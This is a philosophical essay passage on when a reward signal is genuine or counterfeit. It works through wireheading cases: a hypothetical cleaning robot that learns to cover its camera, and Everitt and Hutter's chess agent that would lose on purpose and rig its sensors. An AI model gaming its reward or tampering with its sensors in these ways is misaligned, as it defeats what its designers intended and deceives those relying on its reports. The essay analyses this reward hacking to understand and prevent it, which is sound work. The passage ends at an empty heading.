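Shea's method is to ask which property caused survival. In a reply to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea argues that frogs survived because the things they swallowed were flies. Flies were usually black, but their being black didn't help the frogs survive. Shea compares this to weighing scales, which respond to an object's mass and not its volume, even though bigger objects often weigh more. By this test, calories are a better candidate than sweetness. Shea admits some uncertainty about whether the cause was that the thing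 was a fly or that it was a flying nutritious object. Reward adds another uncertainty, because water and mates bring reward too. If a single signal follows food, water and mates, it can't stand for calories alone. It may stand for something more general, such as benefit to the animal, and then reproductive success becomes a candidate again.

### A creature that enjoys seeing red

A story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski about something like reward tests these choices. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. The kimu on the hill escape them, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone.

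On Millikan's theory, the brain state stands for the absence of snorf, because their absence is what made the state useful. If someone plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, a kimu that runs towards it has received a false signal. On Neander's theory, the state stands for red, so the signal is true even though snorf are present. Pietroski thinks it is absurd to say that kimu represent snorf, since they may never have seen one and might not recognise one if they did. Millikan accepts that kimu represent snorf, and Carolyn Price defends this view, arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red.

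Both sides seem partly right. The kimu sees the flag's colour correctly, but its enjoyment of red spread because it led kimu away from snorf, and now it is leading one towards them. We could therefore separate the visual state from the reward signal. The visual state would stand for red, as Neander's theory implies, and the reward signal would stand for safety, as Millikan's implies. Similarly, the bird's taste state could stand for sweetness and its reward signal for nourishment. A bird that eats an empty pellet would then correctly represent it as sweet but misrepresent it as nourishing. This needn't conflict with Neander's theory, which was about the senses.

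Other philosophers accept that there may be no single answer. Bergman thinks the uncertainty about the frog resembles the ordinary vagueness we tolerate in words like "tall". On this view, the sweetened pellet would be a borderline case, but an electrode's signal would still be false, because it is counterfeit on every reading in the table. Shea would add that learning can give a lever-pressing rat's behaviour a function of its own.

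### Real pain and false alarms

In the online discussion of Heinisch's definition of wireheading, the philosopher David Pearce objected that damaged nerves can cause severe pain when there is no new injury for the pain to signal. This pain is no less bad because it has no signalling role, and we can't sensibly call it counterfeit, so we need a reason to call pleasure counterfeit when it signals nothing. Pearce also suggested that, if we do call such pleasure counterfeit, much of what we value is suspect. Wealth, power and status can seem valuable in themselves because wanting them tended to spread our ancestors' genes.

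Pearce is right that pain from a damaged nerve is real pain, and that pleasure from an electrode would be real pleasure. But in the function account, "counterfeit" describes a signal rather than a feeling, based on what the signal stands for. If pain's function is to mark injury, nerve pain in a healthy foot is real pain but a false signal of injury. Likewise, the electrode's signal can falsely indicate food even if the bird enjoys the stimulation.

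This reply assumes that a feeling can be separated from what it represents. Papineau argues that it can, and that a conscious state could in principle have felt the same while representing something else, or nothing. Dretske connects the two more closely, and would deny that what we feel depends only on the current state of our brains. But a false signal has the same content as a true one, so Dretske needn't say that a false alarm hurts less than a real one.

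Reward signals and pleasure also seem to be separate in the brain. *What is to be Done?* argues that dopamine neurons don't directly encode how pleasant a reward is, because they respond differently to expected and unexpected rewards that are equally pleasant. An experimenter might therefore produce a false reward signal without producing much pleasure.

The function account doesn't settle what a pleasure is worth. Someone who thinks pleasure is good in itself can agree that the electrode misleads the bird about food and still think the pleasure does the bird some good. Similarly, once doctors know that pain in a foot comes from a damaged nerve, they can stop looking for an injury in the foot, but they still have a reason to treat the pain.

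## Which history gives a signal its function

A wild bird's reward signal has one relevant history, the evolution of birds, but a machine that learns from reward has at least three. Evolution shaped its designers, the designers chose its reward, and the reward shaped what the machine does. Abram Demski's *Teleosemantics & Swampman* (2025) describes a similar chain behind a language model, in which evolution optimised a human, the human optimised a training procedure, and the procedure optimised the model.

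If a signal gets its function from its history, we need to know which history counts, because they can disagree.

### Three verdicts on a covered camera

Suppose the cleaning robot that covers its camera works in an office where the only dirt is scraps of paper. Its engineers give it a reward of 1 for every minute in which the camera shows no scraps. An hour of sweeping earns about 40, because people keep dropping paper. Early in training, a dust sheet catches on the camera by chance, and that hour earns 59. The robot learns to drive under the dust sheet. After 1,000 hours of training, it has spent 990 with its camera covered, and those hours have earned 58,410 of its 58,810 units of reward, or more than 99%.

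*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a number of such cases and reports that most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in their reward functions. It argues that they should distrust a new reward function even after extensive testing.

Whether the robot's reward is counterfeit depends on how far back we trace its history. If we go back to evolution, people probably dislike dirt because it often carried disease, so the reward would stand for a floor that makes nobody ill. Paper scraps make nobody ill, so the signal is true, but only by luck, since the robot did nothing to make the floor safe. If we go back only to the engineers, the reward stands for a floor without scraps, and it is counterfeit because there are scraps everywhere. If we look only at training, the robot kept covering its camera because this produced a picture without scraps. If the reward stands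 for such a picture, it is genuine, and the robot earned it by covering the camera.

Evolution need not be a separate source of the robot's function. *Selection is Inescapable*, an essay on biological functions, mentions Millikan's idea that an artefact can get its function from the selection history of its designer's intentions. Evolution gave people a general ability to form plans and carry them out, and the engineers' plan to keep the office tidy is one product of that ability. On this view, evolution explains why the engineers' plan can give the robot a function, but the plan determines what the function is. That leaves the engineers' plan and the training as the two competing sources of function.

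### The collapse argument

There is a good reason to let learning create functions, though siding with the training may seem perverse. Natural selection might explain how a frog represents flies, but it can't directly explain how anyone represents microwave ovens or traffic lights, which are too recent. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, reply that learning is also a kind of selection.

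They imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things aren't. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third neuron that makes the rat eat. When the rat tries things of both colors, only the red ones feed it, so its brain keeps the connection from the red neuron and loses the one from the blue neuron. The surviving connection has the function of making the rat eat, because the brain kept it for doing that.

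The same reasoning about the robot leads somewhere less welcome:

1. A learned habit has the function of producing whatever effect led training to reinforce it.
2. Training reinforced covering the camera because it produced a picture without scraps.
3. So covering the camera has the function of producing such a picture, and it does so every time.
4. A reward is genuine when it follows a habit that has performed its function.
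5. So the robot's rewards are genuine.

Any trick that training had reinforced, not just the dust sheet, would bring genuine rewards. A new trick could bring counterfeit rewards, but only until training reinforced it. When the dust sheet first caught on the camera, covering the camera had no history of reinforcement, so that hour's reward could be counterfeit. A week later, the same dust sheet would be bringing genuine rewards. The distinction between genuine and counterfeit rewards would then be only a distinction between old and new tricks.

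The argument also affects attempts to work out what a neural network represents. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* suggests looking at what training optimised a pattern of activity to do. A pattern could then stand for horses even if it sometimes responds to a cow at night. But suppose the training pictures included cows at night, all labelled "horse". Training would have optimised the pattern to respond to those cows as well, and it would be hard to call the response a mistake.

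One reply to the collapse argument is to deny that learning creates functions. Garson and Papineau discuss an objection from the philosopher Justine Kingsbury, who holds that selection requires something that reproduces. If you weigh two hypotheses and keep one, you have sorted them, but neither has reproduced. Garson and Papineau think this requirement is arbitrary, and that it is enough for one connection to outlast its rivals because of what it does. If Kingsbury is right, the collapse argument's first premise is false, but we also lose Garson and Papineau's explanation of traffic lights.

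But something can persist because of an effect without having that effect as its function. Butlin mentions the philosopher Christopher Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it. Poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Covering the camera looks rather similar, since the dust sheet hides the scraps that would otherwise have lowered the robot's reward.

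Butlin nevertheless follows Shea in thinking that learning from feedback creates functions. Unlike a leak, learning lets a system bring about an outcome reliably. For example, the robot might learn to use a towel if someone took away the dust sheet. Butlin adds that learning always comes from natural selection or from a designer, so the learning process has a function of its own. This point supports the first premise, but it also suggests where the argument goes wrong, since the function of the robot's learning process presumably wasn't to cover cameras.

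### Siding with the engineers

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, argues against using training history to determine a signal's function. It proposes that an AI system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose. A part of the system gets its function from what it contributes to the system's deployment function. If the robot is for cleaning floors, and its reward signal contributes by indicating clean floors, then indicating clean floors is the signal's function.

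This avoids a problem with relying on designers, who often don't know what the parts of a trained network do. The abstract compares such networks to Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. The minerals helped by forming plates, so that was their function.

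The comparison works less well for our robot. The Roman minerals did help, but the robot's habit of covering the camera never helped to clean anything, and the reward signal didn't either in 990 of the robot's 1,000 hours. We can say the robot as a whole is failing, since people deployed it to clean. But a part that gets its function from its contribution may have no function if it has never contributed. We could appeal to the contribution that the engineers expected the signal to make, but then their intention would directly give the signal its function.

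The engineers' intentions can also differ from what they selected. Suppose they train 20 robots and sell copies of the one with the highest reward, without checking any floors. They want clean floors, but they have picked the robot that was best at covering its camera. If a theory gives priority to the designers' selection of robots, the trick counts as a success. It would be better to look at how they chose the reward. If they had tried several measures in the office and kept the camera because its reports matched the state of the floor, they would have selected the signal for indicating clean floors.

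The abstract's main argument for using deployment functions is the practical one that people who study the inside of an AI system usually want to know how well its parts serve the tasks we give it, and where they will fail. But training history is useful for this too. Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, imagines someone using an old bicycle as a spinning wheel. If we didn't fully understand how it worked, learning that it was built as a bicycle would explain why it is such an awkward spinning wheel. Someone who bought our robot would likewise want to know about the dust sheet.

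### When the habit works and the signal fails

A simpler reply to the collapse argument is to reject premise 4. The habit and the signal have different histories, so they can have different functions. Training selected the habit of covering the camera because it produced pictures without scraps, whereas the engineers had selected the reward signal before training began because it indicated floors without scraps. The habit performs its function every hour, but the signal fails to perform its own and was already failing when it strengthened the habit. Whether a reward is genuine depends on whether the signal performs its function, so the robot's rewards are counterfeit no matter how many it has received.

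The same reply works for Olds's rat. If learning gives lever-pressing the function of bringing current, the rat's presses perform that function. But reward signals in rats long predate electrodes, and a few thousand presses don't change what those signals evolved to indicate.

This seems to me the best answer the function account has for the robot and the rat, but it works only if the signal has a function before learning starts. Many learners also learn part of what rewards them. In our first example, a bird came to value a click because the click came before a red pellet, and a rise in the value of its situation can then train other habits before any food arrives. If learning also gave that value its function, the collapse argument would apply to the signal as well as the habit.

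### What goals add

Butlin's main argument concerns whole systems. It starts from Dretske's idea that learning recruits an internal state to control behaviour because of what the state indicates. Dretske counts behaviour that arises this way as action, so on his view the bird acts when it pecks at red pellets.

But so does AlexNet, a program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During its training, which is supervised learning, it guesses a category for each picture, receives the correct label, and adjusts itself to make the correct answer more likely next time. Some pattern inside AlexNet comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and the program learns to answer "panda" because of that correlation. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

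Butlin thinks two differences between supervised and reinforcement learners explain why. A supervised learner is told the right answer, and its own answer doesn't affect which example comes next. A reinforcement learner gets only a reward and a new situation that depends partly on what it just did. A program learning an Atari game may have to make a move that scores nothing to reach a place where it can score heavily. Its learning method credits the earlier move for the later score, so the program comes to make that move because of what it leads to.

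On Butlin's account, a part of a system has a function if learning kept it because of its effects. The system has a goal if it learned to produce its outputs because they contributed to greater reward over a series of steps. Supervised learning can therefore give a system parts with functions, but only something like reinforcement learning gives the system a goal.

Suppose we record our robot's movements and use supervised learning to train a second robot to copy them. The copy will drive under the dust sheet just as reliably. Butlin holds that such mimics are not agents, even if they behave exactly like the agents they copy, because they have the wrong history. The copy has no goal, and no reward has shaped it, so it has no reward that could be counterfeit. We can say only that it matches the recording. The original robot keeps its goal even if the engineers switch off its learning, because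 what it learned still explains why it acts as it does.

But on this account, the original robot's goal is greater reward. Covering the camera serves that goal well. So would breaking into the reward counter and entering a million, even if no robot had ever done it before. Even new exploits are therefore successes by the standard of the robot's goal, which is a stronger conclusion than that of the collapse argument. Calling them counterfeit requires a standard from outside the goal, and we can take one from Butlin's remark about learning. The engineers built the learning process to produce a robot that cleans, so the process failed when it produced one that succeeds at getting reward instead.

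### Signals that learn from people

A signal whose function came before training is harder to find in language models. They learn mostly by predicting the next word in existing text. Butlin counts this as close to supervised learning, so it gives them no goals. Developers often follow this training with reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of the model's answers.

Philosophers disagree about whether training gives a model the right kind of selection history. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call training a form of artificial selection, since settings that reduce the model's errors tend to survive. They point out that it differs greatly from evolution because mutations are random, while training adjusts each setting in the direction that reduces error. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that at least some language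 models meet the conditions for representing things in the world.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the selection-history requirement is a serious and neglected problem for this view. Training on text selects states that help predict text, so the paper concludes that those states represent which words occur together. Later training redirects them towards what people believe, as shown by their writing and ratings, rather than towards the world itself. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, makes a similar objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière. The objection is that teleosemantics was convincing for animals that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, but a language model gets its connection to the world from human raters.

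Suppose a developer trains a network to predict raters' scores and uses its predictions to reward a language model that answers questions about mushrooms. The raters all believe that a certain poisonous mushroom is safe, so the model gets a high reward for saying it is safe. If the conference paper's conclusion extends to the network that supplies the reward, the signal stands for what raters believe, and the reward is genuine. If the signal instead stands for the truth about mushrooms, the reward is counterfeit.

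The raters' mistake helped to train both the habit and the signal, so separating the two is no longer enough to determine the signal's function. We have to look further back, to the developer, who presumably asked for ratings in order to get true answers. That purpose is part of the signal's actual history, and it may be enough to make detecting safe mushrooms the signal's function. But the signal was never any better at detecting safe mushrooms than the raters were. Neander limits what a sensory state represents to what the senses can detect, so she would have a reason to say that the signal represents what the raters believe is safe.

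### Swampman's first meal

All sides in these disputes assume that the learner has some history. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, its matter forms a perfect duplicate of a living man. The duplicate, called Swampman, walks and talks like the man, but nothing selected or designed any part of him, and he has never learned anything.

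If Swampman climbs out of the swamp and eats some blackberries, they taste sweet, his dopamine neurons fire, and he goes back to the same bush the next day. On the causal account, the berries can reward him genuinely because real food set off the signal. On a strict version of the function account, his reward signal has no function, so it stands for nothing. The berries then can't reward him genuinely, and a sweetener with no calories couldn't give him a counterfeit reward either.

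Some defenders of the theory accept results like this. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, describes a man having a heart attack just as a duplicate of him appears, clutching its chest in the same way. On the historical view, only the man's heart is malfunctioning, because it is supposed to pump blood and the duplicate's isn't supposed to do anything. Lalor reports that Millikan and Neander think Swampman could at best "replica-learn", because learning in the full sense has to build on abilities that evolution has already given a function.

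Papineau took this line until a student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked whether it would be all right to kill Swampman and eat him. If Swampman has no beliefs or plans, his moral status would seem to be that of a cow. Papineau agreed that killing him would be wrong, and now gives a different reply. He says teleosemantics is a theory about what beliefs are in the actual world, just as the claim that water is H₂O is about what water is in the actual world. We can imagine a desert traveller gratefully drinking some other clear, tasteless liquid without refuting the claim about water, and we can likewise imagine Swampman and care about what happens to him without refuting teleosemantics.

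Applied to reward, Papineau's reply lets us care whether Swampman finds berries or sweetener, since only the berries will keep him alive, without having to say what his reward signal stands for. But the reply works only while such cases are imaginary, and Papineau accepts that the theory would be in trouble if there were plenty of real Swamppeople. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that we can't dismiss Swampman as fiction, because the objection can be rebuilt without a fictitious creature. Real machines may also pose some difficulty for the reply, because a new invention, like the first mechanical bird, has no predecessors to give it a function.

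Lalor's own solution is to give Swampman a history very quickly. Suppose a fly is buzzing around him when he appears, and he waves it away on his first attempt. If there had been no fly, he would have stopped waving. This feedback explains why his brain keeps the states that control his hand, and Lalor thinks those states are now about the fly.

By this reasoning, the first blackberry might be enough to make Swampman's reward genuine. But the sweetener would produce the same taste and signal, and so the same immediate reason to repeat the action. If one mouthful can give the signal a function, one mouthful of sweetener could give it the function of indicating sweetness. The collapse argument allowed a trick to be counterfeit the first time, but with Lalor's quick history, the reward might be genuine even then.

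A slower history avoids this problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Shea's theory as a response to Swampman because the theory relaxes the demand for an evolutionary past. On that theory, a creature's own survival can be enough to give a signal its function. After a week of eating blackberries, Swampman is alive partly because his reward signal kept sending him back to food, whereas a week of sweetener would have left him starving. The signal could therefore come to represent nourishment within his lifetime, though not at his first meal, because no meal had yet kept him alive.

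### A sum written in gas

Demski offers a way to avoid waiting. We can call something "historically optimised" if some process in its past optimised it, and "structurally optimised" if assuming it serves a purpose predicts its features well. Swampman is only structurally optimised. His tongue responds to sugar, his stomach can digest it, and food is more rewarding when he is hungry. We would expect all of this if his reward system were for getting him fed. If structure is enough, the first blackberry is a genuine reward and the sweetener a counterfeit one.

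On this view, some accidents become meaningful. The universe contains so much gas, constantly rearranging itself, that somewhere its atoms will briefly spell out "1+1=2". Chance better explains gas in general, but Demski thinks we need to be able to consider this patch of gas at this moment, and the hypothesis that it is a meaningful message predicts its arrangement very well. Requiring history is a natural way to rule out meaning in the gas, but it also excludes Swampman, at least at first. Demski treats this as a choice between two useful notions, and points out that Swampman's brain will soon start improving his thoughts, while the sum in the gas disperses at once.

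A commenter on Demski's essay tries to show that Swampman's signals have meaning but the gas's message doesn't. Swampman has one system that produces signals and another that uses them, even though neither has a past. The gas has no such systems, so its message would mean nothing until somebody read it. This distinction seems reasonable, and a reward signal counts as meaningful under it because a learning system uses the signal.

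However, the cleaning robot's structure doesn't settle what its reward signal is for. Its brushes and dustbin are what we would expect in a machine for cleaning floors, but its habit of driving under the dust sheet is what we would expect in a machine for producing blank pictures. The circuit that computes its reward counts scraps in a picture, which fits either purpose. If lightning made a duplicate of the robot in the swamp, the duplicate would have the same brushes and the same habit, and we would still have to decide which of them indicates the signal's function.

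## The evidence account: reward as information about what is valuable

The evidence account is about what a learner can conclude from a reward signal, whereas the function account is about what the signal is for. On this view, the learner can't directly observe which things are valuable, so it pursues this hidden, or latent, value by using the reward signal as a clue. A counterfeit reward is then misleading evidence about latent value.

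Inverse Reward Design treats a written reward as evidence of what a designer wants. The evidence account extends this to every signal a learner receives, including signals that nobody designed, such as those in animals.

Suppose a bird finds an unfamiliar pellet and gives it a 0.5 chance of being valuable. It eats the pellet, and its reward signal fires. Valuable pellets set off the signal 90% of the time and worthless ones 10% of the time, so the signal is nine times likelier if the pellet is valuable. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability,

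P(valuable | signal) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The bird then learns that an electrode in its brain would have set off the signal whatever it ate. The signal was certain either way, so both likelihoods become 1:

P(valuable | signal, electrode) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5

The bird's belief goes back to where it started. It doesn't fall lower, because the electrode is no evidence that the pellet is worthless. If the bird thought there was an even chance of an electrode, its belief would be about 0.63.

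A bird that learned only by the temporal-difference rule couldn't correct itself like this. Ten rewards from the electrode would bring the value of red to 0.65, and only further trials could lower it, even if the bird found out about the electrode.

The evidence account also explains some of the earlier cases well. The experimenter who sends current when and only when a bird swallows real food gives it genuine rewards, because the current is excellent evidence of food. The faulty nerve that happens to fire at ten real meals provides no evidence, even though the bird ends up with a true belief each time. The bird that eats the sweet but empty pellet is reasonable to raise its estimate, because sweetness is usually good evidence of nourishment, but in this case the evidence is misleading.

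### Two jobs for one number

De Font-Reaulx (2026) reaches this view through a puzzle in the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*. In standard reinforcement learning, reward corrects the learner's estimates and is also what the learner is trying to get. The puzzle is whether anything in a person could play both roles.

Inborn signals triggered by food, sex and injury are simple enough to correct our estimates of what is valuable. But if we also pursue these signals for their own sake, science and love are only ways of triggering them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that did the same. Goals we learn, such as our children's wellbeing or a proof of the Goldbach conjecture, are more plausible aims, but learning them seems to require that we already aim at something.

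According to De Font-Reaulx, we pursue a quantity distinct from reward, called "basic value", and reward signals correct our estimates of it. Similarly, light on the retina helps us judge how far away a tree is, but our judgement is about the tree, not the retina. An artificially produced reward resembles an optical illusion, such as a straight stick looking bent in water, which we can discount once we know its source.

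Desires can also change without any new reward signal. In one of the talk's examples, a person wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less.

This removes the usual motive for wireheading, which is wanting the signal for its own sake. If the bird itself switched on the electrode before eating a pellet, it would know that the signal would fire whatever the pellet was like, so its belief would stay at 0.5. Switching on the electrode wouldn't improve the pellet, and the bird would lose a useful test of it.

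### Losing at chess on purpose

Ten years earlier, Everitt and Hutter had found that an agent can treat reward as evidence and still wirehead. In their model, a principal, such as a chess judge, looks at the state of the world, s, and issues an "inner reward" equal to its true utility, u*(s). The agent receives only

r = d(u*(s))

where d is a "delusion function" that describes what the agent's sensors do to the reward on its way in. Honest sensors leave the number unchanged. If the agent has rigged its sensors to report 1 whatever happens, d turns every number into 1. The agent doesn't know u*, so it uses the rewards it receives to work out which of several candidates is the true one. Everitt and Hutter call this value reinforcement learning.

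The chess player has two candidates, both of which give 0 to a neutral position. The true one gives −1 to a loss, and the false one gives +1. The agent sensibly starts by assigning the true candidate a probability of 2/3.

The agent then considers losing on purpose and rigging its sensors to report a reward of 1. Only the false candidate allows a reward of 1 for a lost game, so the agent predicts it would become certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1. A neutral position is worth 0, so the agent prefers to lose.

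The agent mistakenly ignores its own tampering when it interprets the reward, as if the bird switched on the electrode and still treated the signal as nine times more likely from a valuable pellet. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would.

Their solution is to restrict which actions the agent may choose. For each state that an action might lead to, the agent makes two predictions about its reward. One says how likely each reward is, given the condition of its sensors. The other says how likely each reward is, given only its beliefs about what is valuable. The agent may take the action only if the two predictions match. After the rigged loss, the first prediction gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, and the second gives it 1/3, so the agent can't choose that plan. With honest sensors, a loss is worth

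2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

This is worse than 0, so the agent tries not to lose.

Under this restriction, the agent can still learn from rewards, but it can't expect an action to shift its beliefs in a direction it has chosen. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk. Seeing milk in the fridge should make you more confident that there is some, but deciding to look shouldn't. An agent that rigs its sensors is like someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

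An agent that fully understood how tampering affects its sensors wouldn't need the restriction, because it could work out the likely inner reward and aim at that. Everitt and Hutter doubt that designers could usually give an agent this understanding, especially when they can't read its internal states. The restriction requires only that the agent's two predictions match whenever its sensors haven't been tampered with.

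They also tested the idea in a small simulation with 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor conditions: accurate, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. An ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state with its sensors stuck at 3. The restricted agent, which had two states with accurate sensors to calibrate its beliefs, kept to the permitted actions, and under most settings all of these left its sensors accurate.

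The proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also concerns the agent's motives, so it doesn't prevent someone else from rigging the sensors, as Olds did with his rat. A faulty sensor can pass the test by luck. For example, both candidates predict a reward of 0 in a neutral position, so a sensor stuck at 0 causes no mismatch.

### Eating ant larvae

A reward can also mislead when nobody has tampered with it. The AI alignment theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell gave an example in September 2024. They had noticed that people talk as if they could be wrong about their own values, saying things like "I thought I wanted that, but I didn't enjoy it". This suggests that people can learn about their values, but what to value doesn't seem to follow from facts about the world. Wentworth and Lorell proposed that reward signals provide the evidence people learn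 from.

In one example, someone tries escamoles for the first time and enjoys the taste, which raises their estimate of the dish's value. They then hear that escamoles are ant larvae, imagine them squirming, and feel disgusted, which lowers the estimate. Someone else mentions that the dish is healthy. This produces no feeling, but the estimate rises again because the person already values health. Finally, they realize that they would probably feel disgusted about eating any insect, whether or not they had a deeper objection. The disgust therefore tells them little about what they value, so they reverse part of the earlier drop.

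Statisticians call this explaining away. Wet pavement suggests that it rained, but less strongly once you know that a sprinkler was on. The inborn aversion to insects is an alternative explanation, like the bird's electrode, but a less complete one. A real objection to the dish might also have contributed to the disgust, so the person reverses only part of the drop.

On the evidence account, whether a reward is genuine depends on what the person values, which may differ from what evolution favoured. When a couple uses contraception, their pleasure in sex may be counterfeit on a version of the function account that ties this pleasure to reproduction. It can still be genuine on the evidence account, because it may be good evidence of a closeness they both value.

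### Evidence that always leans the same way

The bird could discount the electrode because it found out about it. A steady bias that it never suspects is harder to escape.

De Font-Reaulx describes learning with a model in which a hidden parameter, θ, fixes the basic value of each step the agent takes. The agent never sees θ, but after each step it receives an observation, o, that depends partly on θ. It can assign a probability to each possible θ and update those probabilities by Bayes's rule. Its estimates will then settle on the right values if its model of the world is sound and the evidence isn't systematically misleading.

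An agent can also do without these probabilities and simply put o in place of r in the temporal-difference rule. Its estimates will still converge, under the usual technical assumptions, if the signal is right on average:

E[o | step] = basic value of that step

Suppose red pellets have a basic value of 0.6. If half the signals are 0.4 and half are 0.8, they average 0.6, and the errors tend to cancel. But suppose sugar in the pellets adds 0.3 to every signal, raising their average to 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bird's estimate will pass the correct value at around the eleventh trial and continue towards 0.9. De Font-Reaulx gives a similar case, in which healthy eating has basic value but the signal follows sugar.

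Bayes's rule alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every red pellet is sweet and worthless, and the bird treats each signal as independent evidence that red pellets are valuable. The odds multiply by nine each time, so after three pellets its belief rises from 0.5 to more than 0.998. A bird that had considered sweeteners would realise that one sweetener could explain all three signals, and would be less confident.

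### Evidence of what?

Reward can be misleading evidence only if there is something for it to mislead the agent about. In Everitt and Hutter's model, that is the principal's utility function, so the standard comes from someone other than the agent, as it does on the intent account. Wild birds and most people have no principal, so this standard can't apply to them.

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that strengthens or weakens motivation in proportion to its size. In the talk, de Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who pursues holiness. Kurt's estimates of how holy things are can explain everything he does, even if nothing in the world is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats whether anything could make such estimates accurate as a further question.

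This may be enough for psychology, but the distinction between genuine and counterfeit reward also depends on whether the things that seem valuable really are. For example, if nothing is holy, a cathedral gives Kurt no better evidence of holiness than an electrode would.

Wentworth and Lorell offer more of an answer in a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They imagine a television that shows a strange computer-generated object. No such object exists outside the television, but viewers can recognise it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch they had missed. The object is real to the extent that assuming a single object makes the images easier to predict. In the same way, a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of values would account for most of their reward signals. Wentworth and Lorell accept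 that reward signals might not fit such a pattern for anyone, in which case the sceptic is right and there are no values to learn about.

The evidence account gives plausible results when counterfeit rewards are rare. If a bird gets 95 rewards from food and five from an electrode, the five look like interference with an otherwise clear pattern. But a laboratory rat might get nearly all its rewards from a lever that delivers current, and the simplest explanation of its signals might be that it values current. Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up allows for a change in values when two sets of values explain the signals better than one. By this test, enough time with the electrode could turn the rat's counterfeit rewards into genuine ones. The collapse argument leads to much the same conclusion about tricks that training has reinforced.

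Other critics doubt that there is a fixed set of values to discover. One reader of the ant larvae example argued that when people outgrow a teenage ideal, their values have changed, and they haven't found out what they valued all along.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes a related objection in *Valence & Normativity*. He argues that our sense of things as good or bad comes ultimately from inborn drives, through experience and reflection, and sees no obvious reason why this process should lead to any definite result. In mathematics, the axioms determine which theorems follow. But people who reflect on their desires can come to prefer a different way of thinking, which then affects all their later reflection. Their conclusions might depend on the path they took, or they might keep cycling through the same views. Even if each person's desires did settle, the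 results might differ between people, because their drives vary in strength.

Suppose two people read the same two books in a different order. One book praises gut feelings and the other warns against them, and each reader accepts whichever book comes first and dismisses the other. Later, both hear about escamoles, a dish of ant larvae, and feel disgust. The reader who began with the praise keeps the disgust, and the reader who began with the warning overrides it. An ideal user of Bayes's rule would reach the same final belief in either order. If people's desires depend on the order of their experiences, those desires don't behave much like estimates of a fixed quantity.

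Wentworth and Lorell reply that they are describing how the brain models the world, and that the model might be wrong. A program could have a built-in belief that it is watching the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, when it is connected to a webcam. It would try to learn the positions of patterns that don't exist. This reply defends their account of how people think, but it doesn't help us decide which rewards are genuine, because that requires the patterns to exist, at least in the sense that the object on the television does.

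### The slot in the algorithm

Byrnes and de Font-Reaulx disagreed more fundamentally in the comments on *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes's post about how to choose rewards for future AI systems. De Font-Reaulx, writing as paul dfr, distinguished two interpretations of a reward signal. On the constitutive interpretation, the agent is optimising for the signal itself. On the evidential interpretation, the signal is evidence of something else that the agent is optimising for.

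Byrnes replied that a reward function is just whatever function fills the reward slot in the algorithm. Running the algorithm gradually produces a trained agent, and computer scientists can then study how that agent relates to the function. Depending on the algorithm, the agent might care about reward or might not even know it exists.

Byrnes asked who was doing the "interpreting". If it was the programmer, the interpretation didn't seem to matter, since the code will do the same thing however anyone interprets it. Byrnes also asked de Font-Reaulx to name one algorithm of each kind if he meant that some are constitutive and others evidential.

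De Font-Reaulx agreed that "interpretation" was probably a poor choice of word. Reward plays two roles, which are to determine what counts as success for the agent and to signal whether it has succeeded. In temporal-difference learning, the same number does both, so that algorithm is constitutive. An evidential algorithm would pursue a hidden quantity θ and observe only

r = θ + ε

where ε is random noise. De Font-Reaulx didn't know of a well-known algorithm that fitted this description exactly, but thought that some Bayesian methods could be adapted to it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot has to infer what a person wants while working with them, uses similar ideas.

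Some formal work also models agents that pursue things they can't perceive. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice in Dominica, who donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa and will probably never see the result.

I think this answers Byrnes, but only for some learners. The convergence result in de Font-Reaulx's talk puts noisy evidence into the ordinary temporal-difference rule, which does the same arithmetic whether the signal is evidence or the aim itself. If a learner uses only this rule, nothing in its code makes the signal evidence. The code is different if the learner also keeps a model of where its signals come from. When such a learner is told about the electrode, it lowers its estimate of the pellet without another trial. People can apparently do this with ant larvae, but we would need experiments to learn whether a bird can.

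### Reward that isn't about anything

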